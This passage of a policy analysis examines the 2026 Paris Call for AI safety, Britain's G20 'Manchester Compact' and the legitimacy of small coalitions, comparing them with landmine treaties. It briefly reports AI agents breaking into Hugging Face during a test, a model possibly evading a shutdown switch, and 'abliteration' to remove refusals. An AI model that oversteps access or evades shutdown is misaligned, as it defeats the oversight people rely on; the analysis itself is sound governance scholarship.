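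On accountability, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognized. Those authorities are to oversee compliance throughout a model's life, with help from independent evaluators. Governments recognize that the law needs to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to work on a governance structure with independent oversight.

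The signatories also deal with "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Anyone can try this on an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. Developers "acknowledge" the risk and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of open models, but they make no specific commitments.

The third commitment is to share information about incidents and build early-warning systems. Companies and governments would agree on how to classify incidents and tell each other about serious incidents and warning signs of serious harm. Governments also commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks.

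That last promise is one of the firmest governments made in Paris. But its reach is limited because much of the frontier industry's staff works in the United States, whose government did not sign. Norway can listen to an engineer from San Francisco, but it can do little if an American employer fires or sues them.

### A switch for models still in training

The developers' most concrete new promise is to install "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". Most earlier promises about testing concerned models that companies were about to release. But a model can do damage before then, when outsiders know least about it because only the company's own staff can use it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test run, and both companies have now endorsed the new promise by signing the Paris Call.

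Developers promise to have a switch, but they don't say what would make them use it. The examples in the text are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", so a company that had only restricted a misbehaving model could argue that it had kept its promise. No one has to check that the switch works, which would matter most with a model that was trying to avoid it.

The mechanism also covers only operations "within their control", which is fair, since nobody can switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. Two of the signatories, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, publish some of their models for download, and the promise does not cover those copies.

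### What each hedge takes back

Many of the other promises come with similar qualifications.

| Promise | Qualification | What it takes back |
|---|---|---|
| Developers support testing by independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | A developer can decide that a model does not need it |
| The same promise | "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | A developer need not give evaluators more access than it already does |
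| Developers can shut down their models | "within their control" | Copies that other people run are exempt |
| Signatories publish what their evaluations find | "non-sensitive" | The most alarming results may stay secret |
| Signatories ensure compliance with safety standards | "established or recognized by competent national authorities" | Where a government has set no standard, there is nothing to comply with |
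| Signatories share information on incidents | They "recognize the value of" stronger arrangements | Nobody has a duty to report a particular incident |
| Signatories consider a mechanism for cooperation | "exploring whether" it "would help" | They may conclude that it would not |

Some of these are reasonable. A public report on how a model helped testers design a pathogen could also help an attacker. "Proportionate to the risk" makes sense too, because the signatories include Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters and has little reason to pay for the tests a frontier laboratory needs.

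The phrase "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" is much harder to defend, because existing practice was the problem. Under the Paris wording, Anthropic could again decline to give Britain's institute a new model and say that it had followed its usual arrangements. The phrase also adds a second hedge to a sentence that already contained "where appropriate".

The promise to disclose known risks has no such qualification. But developers didn't say whom they would tell, or when, and the largest ones already publish some of this information when they release a model.

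The published copies differ in at least one way that affects the strength of the text. In the version on the Canadian prime minister's website, the signatories call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The French version, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version add "verification". Canada first posted its page about an hour before France did, so the word may have been added late, or the Canadians may have had an older draft. The signatories never mention verification again, and none of the three commitments specifies who would verify what.

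### Six countries or nine

The official lists of signatories differ, and so do the press reports that relied on them. The first column below comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the second comes from the Dutch government's page.

| | Canadian list, November 9 | Dutch list, November 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
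| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Other groups | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

The two lists are mostly compatible because, according to the Canadian page, the text remained open and updates would follow. By the next morning, the six countries and ten companies had become nine of each. Stanciuc still gave the earlier numbers that evening, so many readers will have missed that Britain and Japan had signed. The Dutch page gives November 9 as the date all nine governments signed. Either the last three signed late that day, or Dutch officials added their names without changing the date.

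Burnham's presence on the call suggests that Britain was missing from the first list because it was delayed, not because it refused. It is unclear why Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, is no longer listed. It may have withdrawn, or one of the lists may be wrong. The four research and civil society groups are also missing, possibly because the Dutch list has headings only for governments and companies.

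The nine countries in this coalition have about 340 million people, only 4% of the world's population. Five of September's 20 countries signed again, and Germany, Australia, Singapore and Kenya are among the 15 that didn't. It isn't known whether Macron invited them. He did recruit Britain and Japan, which, along with France, were three of the six most prominent countries that had stayed out of the Call for Control.

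The companies' signatures make the coalition's breadth harder to measure. The nine countries host only a small share of frontier AI development, but two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed. In terms of the ten-state example, companies based in the powerful and reluctant state A signed a fairly blunt text that A itself did not. A company can thus extend a coalition's reach into a country whose government refuses to join, though it can speak only for its own conduct and cannot pass laws or appoint inspectors.

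### Washington, Beijing, Google and Meta

Stanciuc names the United States, China, Google and Meta as the main absentees. None of them appears to have given a reason.

Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that Donald Trump had already opposed Burnham's push for global AI rules in September. His opposition would explain an American refusal in general, but it explains a refusal of this text less well, because the signatories left safety standards to national authorities and dropped the idea of a new UN institution, which the September leaders had wanted to explore. Bessent's participation also shows that Washington was willing to join the discussion.

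*US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that China signed the Paris statement in February 2025 and Britain did not. This time their positions were reversed. Macron may never have asked China. At Evian he had spoken of democracies setting common standards and of the danger of frontier models in the hands of "authoritarian regimes", though he still accepted Bahrain.

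Google, Meta and xAI did not sign in Paris, though all three had made the Seoul commitments, which the Paris signatories cite as groundwork. Google's absence is unlikely to reflect hostility to common standards, since Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an American-led standards body in June. Google may have preferred to wait for Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted duties that some of their closest rivals had not, which gave them a commercial reason to want those duties light.

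### CeSIA's objection

Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and points out that there are no shared risk limits. CeSIA had made the argument behind this objection before, in *Attachez vos ceintures*, which compared AI with aviation and with ordinary products. In Europe, an outside body must certify a pressure cooker or a bag of cement before anyone can sell it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce the dangers, but they do so themselves, against levels of "acceptable risk" that they have chosen.

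The Paris Call does not mention shared thresholds, although ministers at Seoul had hoped to develop proposals for them by early 2025. Without a threshold, an evaluation cannot establish whether a model is too dangerous to release. Suppose testers find that a model helps novices complete 40% of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. The developer can publish the number in the agreed format and release the model anyway, because nobody has said whether 40% is too high.

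CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* calls for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which writes safety standards for nuclear power and sends inspectors. This body could set common "red lines" for AI and check that countries respect them. CeSIA expects developers to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It also cites 145 university professors in Germany who had called for binding safety rules.

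Neither Macron nor the companies seem to have replied. They could have argued that governments need comparable measurements before they can agree on a limit, and that the text leaves room for national authorities to impose one. Not all safety specialists shared CeSIA's disappointment. The Canadian list includes SaferAI and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organization. Bengio had seen the Seoul commitments as a useful step that still needed regulation, and he may have seen this text the same way. Still, CeSIA was right that the text lacked limits, and the Seoul promise not to build or release a model above a company's own threshold was stricter than anything the developers added in Paris.

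### When companies help with the wording

No public account shows who drafted the Paris Call or which words the companies requested. The Call was published on the day of the meeting, so most of the text was probably written beforehand. Readers can only infer from the published text any influence the companies had on it.

The signatories describe loss of control without hedging, but they hedge twice in a single sentence about requiring developers to let outsiders test their models. The passage on liability begins with people who suffer large-scale damage and ends with the aim of giving AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". This is what one would expect if the companies had a say, but it doesn't prove they did, because France wants its own AI industry to grow and could have written both passages without their help.

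The companies had little reason to resist blunt language about danger. Altman and Amodei had been blunter at the Security Council than most of the governments there. The companies had more reason to resist a duty to let evaluators in, which takes time and may reveal secrets. Macron also had reason to soften the draft for the signatories he most wanted, probably OpenAI and Anthropic. If he did, Underdal's law applied to companies as it usually does to states, and it limited their obligations more than the language about danger.

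When governments and companies sign the same text, it is also less clear who has promised what. In the Paris text, "We commit to ensure strict compliance" could mean that governments will enforce the standards or that companies will obey them, so a regulator and a developer can each read it as the other's job. At Seoul the companies had their own document, so it was clear who had made each promise.

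In return, the governments got written promises from several developers. In September they had asked for mandatory testing and enough access for evaluators, but no company was obliged to respond. The November promises were weaker than those requests, but the public can check whether companies keep them. OpenAI, for example, said it will be able to stop a model in the middle of training, and a journalist or a member of parliament can now ask whether it can.

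The Paris Call is also stronger than the commitment that AI executives signed with Trump at the White House six weeks earlier, which left audits to the companies' own boards. In Paris, companies accepted, in hedged terms, oversight by national authorities and a role for independent evaluators. So the companies' involvement alone doesn't determine how weak a text will be, and which governments they are dealing with also seems to matter.

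The signatories did not say who would build the common framework or when it should be ready. One of them, Burnham, was already planning to take AI safety to the G20. Three weeks after signing, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he urged all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

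## Britain's plan for the G20 in 2027: taking the language to a wider group

Andy Burnham now wants the G20 to adopt wording much like that of the two small coalitions. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members include the United States, China, Russia and India, none of which signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call.

Burnham announced the plan at the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) quotes him as promising to work toward "a common set of global principles and standards". He offered Britain as an "honest broker". According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, his reasons were that Britain is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU, and works with China, India and Brazil.

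### Four guardrails

The proposal was named the Manchester Compact on November 30, when the Prime Minister's Office published four "guardrails", each one clause long. They build on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

| Guardrail | Closest earlier wording | Still to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what we want, and we can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Call for Control: AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | What to do about a model that fails this test |
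| Developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly | Paris Call: signatories share information on incidents | What counts as an incident, and who receives the reports |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Call for Control: qualified outside evaluators with enough access | Who chooses the experts, and whether a developer can refuse them |
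| AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors | Paris Call, on misuse | Who counts as a bad actor, and what happens to models that anyone can download |

Burnham's own AI Security Institute had just told him that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always behaves as intended. A government that took the first guardrail literally might therefore have to keep some models from being built or released, but Burnham did not draw that conclusion.

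He spoke more bluntly about the danger than about the remedy. He warned of systems that "could build themselves without human control" and of a "dangerous tipping point", but did not mention mass death or biological weapons.

Burnham had presented the same four points to a committee of MPs earlier that day, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", an idea that the published guardrails leave out. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, asked whether the companies would cooperate, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading labs had told him they were worried and that intervention was needed, which is encouraging but does not commit the labs to admitting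 outside experts.

### What is settled so far

G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Britain takes over the presidency at the Miami summit in December 2026. As chair, it can put AI at the top of the agenda without other members' approval. Burnham has also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

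The government has promised that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards "for discussion" before Miami. It has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

The compact is only a proposal, as EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) points out. Burnham called the four principles "the start of a conversation" and told MPs that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom here".

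The government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This leaves the government free to adjust its position during the talks. But Britain will also be asking other governments to support independent checks when its own institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

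The schedule is slow given that Burnham told MPs the "decisive decisions" would have to be taken in this period, as the Manchester summit was almost a year away. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham's timetable could still "shift dramatically", judging by his first four months in office.

### How the G20 adopts a text

The G20 has no charter, voting rule or permanent secretariat. The country holding the presidency prepares drafts, and the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate them over the year. Ministers may also issue their own statements, and the leaders adopt a declaration by consensus at the end. None of these texts is legally binding, but *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) points out that national governments cite the G20's language when they act at home.

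Britain will have less control than it had at Bletchley. It can again choose the subject and write the first draft, but it did not choose the G20's members, and any of them can object.

Members have sometimes worked around an objection. In their 2022 Bali declaration, the leaders wrote that "most members" strongly condemned the war in Ukraine and then added that there were "other views". When the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, leaders there adopted a declaration that included a passage on AI. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argued afterwards that Washington was making a mistake, because rules and standards shape markets "as much as silicon and compute". That argument is decent for trade but weaker for frontier safety, where the other members would mostly be making rules for companies they don't host.

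Judging by what G20 members have signed before, Britain has a much better chance of getting them to agree on a sentence about the danger of AI than on one about who must do what. Fifteen of the 19 member countries, including the United States, China and India, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm. Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa did not. Only eight of the 19 signed either of the autumn 2026 texts: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa, Turkey and Britain.

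The G20 also tends to discuss AI calmly. Turobov (2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. He sees this as evidence of a cooperative framework deliberately insulated from great-power rivalry. But consensus drafting would produce the same result even among bitter rivals, since no government is likely to accept a sentence that casts it as the opponent.

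### The Carolina Principles

Britain has already accepted a G20 text that other governments could use against the compact. The United States, which held the presidency in 2026, hosted innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on September 1 and 2. According to Stan, a White House official said beforehand that the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

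According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), the ministers reached consensus, with all G20 members backing principles that favor using each sector's existing regulators and aiming rules at demonstrated harms instead of hypothetical risks. C4IP (2026), an American group that campaigns for intellectual property rights, thanked the hosts for these "Carolina Principles" and welcomed their attention to the costs of delaying innovation.

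A government that dislikes the compact can now quote this language. Nobody has yet lost control of AI on a catastrophic scale, so an objector can call the danger hypothetical. Britain can answer that AI agents have already broken into other organizations' systems. Burnham also told MPs that Britain's cyber agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The compact, as published, does not require a new regulator either. But British negotiators will have to argue that their plan fits the Carolina Principles before they can argue its merits.

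### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump's statements leave a narrow opening. He had called warnings of an existential threat from AI a "hoax" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

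Burnham seems to have chosen his vocabulary with this in mind. He told MPs he was using "President Trump's phrase" when he spoke of guardrails. The shared word may help start a conversation, but it hides a disagreement. Trump could accept companies' voluntary precautions as guardrails, while Burnham wants outsiders to be able to check them.

At Chapel Hill, China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, supported the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards and called for a governance system with broad consensus, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). China has also built its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On July 16 in Shanghai, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement to establish it, according to Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

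Jiang also called open-source development part of AI's nature and a way to narrow the gap between countries. This view may conflict with Burnham's fourth guardrail, since a developer that publishes a model for download cannot keep it from bad actors.

The two governments may also deal with each other directly. In September the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. An understanding between them would make Britain's task much easier, but it would also reduce the need for a broker.

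### The chair's options

Britain could settle for a weaker text that everyone accepts. The principle that humans must stay in control of AI might survive, since even Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September that humans must control it. Disclosure and independent checks are more likely to be dropped because they would require companies and governments to act. The G20 could then endorse human control without including the measures needed to check whether humans have it.

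A strong text signed only by willing governments would avoid this. Britain could open it for signature alongside the summit, and the eight G20 countries that signed an autumn text would be the obvious candidates. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) noted in October that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate, and urged Britain to help.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, also for Chatham House, thinks Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI but needs the United States and China on board. The distribution of computing power supports his view, since middle powers couldn't stop a dangerous training run in either country. Sponsoring a text that Washington and Beijing had refused would also make it harder for Britain to act as an honest broker between them.

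The easiest fallback is a chair's statement. If the talks failed, Britain could publish its own account of what most members wanted, as it did with the more ambitious ideas at Bletchley. It could also try the Bali method and record the disagreement in the common declaration, which would need the objectors' consent but not their agreement on the substance.

Politico's account suggests that Britain will first seek G20 consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI, based on the four principles. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of that account, describes a "coalition of the willing" in which Burnham hopes to unite wealthy countries around common standards. This is probably the most realistic start, because AI standards were already on the agenda at Chapel Hill and existing institutes could do much of the work without a new body. But China is outside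 the institutes' network and prefers the UN, and a standard for measuring a danger doesn't settle how much of it is acceptable.

The obstacles in Politico's account are American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, a tight timetable and divisions within the British government. Burnham admitted he had needed persuading to give AI its own minister in the Cabinet. When he said how much the issue had grown in his four months in office, some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked the remark on WhatsApp.

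Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who rallied governments behind stronger financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Leaders at Brown's London summit in 2009 created the Financial Stability Board, the kind of international body that Washington now asks the G20 not to build for AI. But Brown was responding to a crisis that had already hurt every member, while Burnham is trying to get agreement before an AI crisis happens. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that a crisis could bring about global coordination on AI too, and recommends preparing for one.

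The United States still chairs the Miami summit, which the Chapel Hill statement was meant to prepare for. If the leaders endorse the Carolina Principles there, the G20's newest agreed language when Britain begins its presidency will express a preference for "demonstrated harms".

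## What small coalitions gain and lose in legitimacy

If the G20 talks fail and Britain turns to a coalition of willing governments, the countries outside it will want to know why they should take its text seriously. The coalition could answer that it represented them, that it drafted the text fairly, or that the text works. These are separate claims, and a small group rarely has good evidence for all three.

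### Representation, procedure and results

Representation depends on who took part and whom they could speak for. Procedure depends on whether outsiders saw a draft, whether anybody answered their objections, and whether qualified people checked the evidence. Results are what the text does for the safety of people, including those whose governments took no part.

Political scientists often call fair representation and procedure "input legitimacy" and good results "output legitimacy". Falkner's 2015 working paper *A minilateral solution for global climate change?* applies both terms to climate talks and concludes that the conflict between the two kinds of legitimacy cannot be entirely resolved.

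The AI texts of 2026 have the same problem. The UN co-chairs' summary came out of a process open to every member state, but it gave nobody anything to do about frontier AI. The Paris Call came from a small group that worked in private, but in it OpenAI and Anthropic promised to be able to shut down a model during training. If they keep that promise, they will protect people in countries that never saw a draft.

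Any claim to legitimacy based on results is weak until the results are known. Anyone can count a text's signatures on the first day, but it may take years to find out whether the text made AI safer. Until then, a small coalition is asking outsiders to accept its legitimacy without that evidence.

Expertise can give a small group some legitimacy. Specialists, not governments, have the final say over the content of the International AI Safety Report, which is a good reason to believe what they say about the risks but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

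### Eckersley's Climate Council

Climate negotiators debated the legitimacy of small coalitions first. At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, all the parties negotiated for two weeks but failed to produce a treaty. At the end, a few leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, met separately and agreed on a short political statement, the Copenhagen Accord. This self-selected group had no mandate. Falkner thinks the group succeeded because it avoided the hardest question, how to divide the burden of cutting emissions. The accord resembles the autumn AI texts, whose sponsors also found it easier to agree on a warning than on duties.

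The political scientist Robyn Eckersley called deals of this kind "exclusive minilateralism". According to Fair Observer's summary of her argument, countries often negotiate these deals in private after larger talks have failed, and the deals offer a way past an impasse but tend to lack legitimacy. As an alternative, Falkner writes, she proposed in 2012 a Climate Council of between eight and 23 countries, including "the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable". Its members would negotiate a deal and then take it to the full membership of the UN climate convention for approval, so they could not impose it on the rest.

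Falkner doubts that this would work. Including the countries that suffer most from climate change would bring into the council the dispute that had already stalled the larger talks, while leaving them out would deprive it of the legitimacy it was designed to have. He also thinks the proposal is wrong about what the large emitters wanted. They wanted to set their own targets, which the larger talks were already moving toward allowing, rather than have a privileged seat for negotiating binding ones.

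Eckersley's three categories don't fit AI neatly. Measured by computing power, the United States and China are both the most capable and the most responsible countries, and neither joined the Call for Control or the Paris Call. The most vulnerable countries are harder to identify, because an AI system beyond anyone's control could threaten all of them, whereas rising seas threaten some far more than others. The sponsors of the Call for Control followed one part of her design, perhaps without knowing it, when they referred the idea of a new institution to the UN's members, a step the Paris signatories dropped.

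### Forum shopping and rival clubs

Poorer countries often have no part in writing the rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. Of the eleven non-member countries that helped negotiate it, five were Latin American, the rest were rich, and none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee in 2025, after the text was final.

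Countries invited to a summit as guests can influence the discussion, but they have no veto, and the host decides whether to invite them again. For the G7 summit at Evian, France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to take part in preparatory work and some sessions. *Évian 2026* (2026), from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, welcomed this "flexible geometry" as a way for a closed club to listen to more countries. It also observed that AI executives had sat with the leaders almost as equals, and said the new format raised "profound questions" about legitimacy and representation.

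A government can also use a small forum to escape a larger one. The Bush administration set up the Asia-Pacific Partnership on climate as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol. According to Falkner, many people saw it as a "laggards' club". It closed after five years with little discernible effect on emissions. *Exclusive Minilateralism* (McGee 2011) describes several selective climate forums of this period that states opposed to Kyoto's binding targets had promoted. A government that moves to a smaller forum may therefore be trying to do less, and an AI coalition whose members prefer voluntary promises to law could face the same suspicion.

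Small coalitions can also prompt rivals to form their own. Alden and Chan (2025), in *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, suggested that China's planned AI cooperation organization could be read as a counterpart to the G7. They feared a split into a G7 system and a Chinese-led one, with separate technical standards. The United States has its own project, Pax Silica, which covers the AI supply chain from minerals and chips to models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in June 2026 after France initially objected. Brookings argues that countries like these will keep aligning with Washington by default unless they build their own framework.

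### What China and developing countries want

Chinese officials have consistently said that the UN should be the main channel for AI rules. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes this case most fully. It proposes a UN-centered system and complains that a "zero-sum game mindset", visible in export controls, is shrinking the room for cooperation. The paper is not a government statement, but the conference is based in Beijing, and contributors came from Chinese state research bodies as well as Alibaba, Tencent and several foreign universities.

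The contributors took catastrophic risk seriously. They included a section on preventing major global risks and credited China's own policy documents with addressing loss of control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the project's two leaders, had criticized the 2025 Paris summit for neglecting extreme risks. This suggests that China's quarrel with the small coalitions is more about who writes the rules than whether the danger exists. A Western-led group could therefore lose China's support over procedure even if Chinese officials agreed with everything it said about the danger.

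China is also acting without universal agreement. The members of its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization are a minority of the world's states too. China can argue that its group is more representative because it gives more weight to poorer countries, but the organization has yet to show results.

Developing countries don't have a single position. In Geneva, delegations mostly asked for access to AI and the capacity to govern it, and Schwab and colleagues note that many governments see a fair share of the benefits as the more pressing concern. But they also found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the 20 jurisdictions they studied, and that Brazil and Chile were legislating ahead of several G7 members. A rich country that excludes poorer ones, assuming they care only about access, may be excluding governments with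 stricter plans than its own.

### How a coalition can answer

The easiest reply to the charge of exclusion is that anyone may join later, but outsiders may need an incentive to do so. The GATT, a trade agreement, began with 23 countries, and its successor had 161 members by 2015. Falkner points out that countries joined because members got lower tariffs and access to each other's markets, and outsiders did not. Signatories of the Call for Control get nothing comparable. Its sponsors could offer benefits such as help with testing models or early warnings of serious incidents, but sharing warnings only with members would leave everyone else less safe.

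A country that joins later also accepts words that others chose. Sponsors could reduce this problem, without giving anyone a veto, by publishing a draft, inviting comments for a few weeks and setting a date to revise the text. Støre and Stubb moved faster by skipping such steps. They had an argument for speed in September 2026, but it will be weaker for a G20 text that Britain has a year to prepare.

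Regional balance helps too, although it is easy to overrate. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call, so neither text is backed only by rich countries. But Kenya has no authority to speak for Nigeria, and a few signatures from a continent show only that some of its governments find a text acceptable, not that they helped write it.

The better defense of small coalitions is that broader agreements can leave out the risks. The New Delhi declaration had far more support than either autumn text but does not mention risk. If a person in a poor country died in an epidemic started with an AI model's help, her government's endorsement of the declaration would have done little for her. Broad representation is valuable partly because it should lead to texts that protect the people represented, and a text that omits the gravest dangers does not protect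 them.

This is a good argument for publishing a plain warning without universal consent, but not for much more. The same person might be more likely to die for lack of a clinic than from the danger in the warning, and her government may have been right to spend its influence on access to medical AI. A small coalition can tell her government about a danger, but it has no special authority to decide which danger matters most to her.

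### The landmine and cluster munitions treaties

Supporters of small coalitions often want an example of willing states going ahead and the others gradually following. The best-known candidate is the 1997 treaty against landmines. It began with a failure in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the consensus body that in November 2026 could not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 1996 the convention's members tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one elsewhere.

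The governments negotiating the Mine Ban Treaty finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 governments signed it in Ottawa that December. Cambodia, Mozambique and other countries with many mine victims took part, so some of the people most at risk were represented. The United States wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula. The other governments refused, which kept the ban intact but meant the United States did not sign.

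Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the same consensus body failed to act on them. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, says the earlier treaty inspired the resulting 2008 treaty.

| | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 166 before the recent withdrawals; 161 after them, if nobody has joined since | More than 100 |
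| Major powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Withdrawals since 2025 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | Lithuania |

The landmine treaty achieved a great deal among its members. They have destroyed more than 53 million mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2026). Clearance continues, and MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) puts the land cleared in 2025 at 163 square kilometers.

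The evidence on how the mine ban treaty affects countries that don't join is mixed. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States, without joining, produced no new mines, paid more for clearance than any other country, and used mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. Until 2024 it also transferred none of the banned mines. The treaty may deserve some credit, but American policy had other causes too. President Clinton had been an early champion of a ban, and later presidents went back and forth on whether to join.

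The United States mostly kept to the landmine treaty's rules for more than two decades without joining, but in late 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send mines to Ukraine. The Stimson Center's *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention* argues that this decision weakened the treaty. In December 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the geographic limits on American use of mines. Russia, which also never joined, has used mines extensively in Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*.

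### The withdrawals

Russia's invasion of Ukraine also broke the consensus among the Ottawa Treaty's members. According to Transcend, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on December 27, 2025, Finland on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* summarizes their reasoning that a country facing a larger enemy is at a disadvantage if it accepts limits the enemy does not. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) replied that mines might harm these countries' own citizens more than any attacker. It also noted that Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025 was unprecedented.

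Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) explains that a withdrawal takes effect six months after notice or, if the country is still at war at that point, when the war ends. Ukraine, which had used mines since 2022, instead announced that it was suspending the treaty. The other members rejected this because the treaty does not allow suspension.

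Members responded more gently to the withdrawals, expressing "regret" in the final report of their December 2025 meeting and calling the withdrawals a setback. Abramson records that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text was not strong enough. The coalition had at first avoided weak compromise wording, but it had grown large enough that its own texts now included some.

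Landmines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the rise partly to new use and production, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) points to the civil war in Myanmar and to Syria. The European withdrawals can't have contributed much, since the first took effect four days before the end of the year.

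### Why models are not mines

A government that wants to leave the landmine treaty, which is a binding ban, has to give notice, explain itself to the other members and wait. The 2026 AI declarations are not binding, so a signatory can stop taking part without telling anyone, and its name would still be on the list.

The parties to the mine treaty also controlled the weapons they gave up. Norway could destroy its own mines without US approval, but most signatories of the Call for Control have no frontier models to restrict. The Paris Call has an advantage in this one respect, because two of the leading makers signed it.

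Partial success also protects people less from some AI risks than from landmines. If ten countries have a million mines each and eight destroy theirs, eight million mines are gone and fewer people will step on one. If ten companies could each train a model capable of escaping human control and eight accept strict limits, the other two can still train one, and the harm could spread beyond the countries where they work. The eight have lowered the odds, perhaps by a lot, but they haven't protected people in their own countries the way clearing a minefield does.

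Mines were also an old technology with a known record of injuries, so campaigners could show governments the victims and negotiators could define the weapon. The worst AI risks still lie ahead, and the definition of a dangerous model changes as models improve. Frontier AI is also central to the economic and military competition between the two largest powers, whereas most armies thought until 2022 that they could do without landmines.

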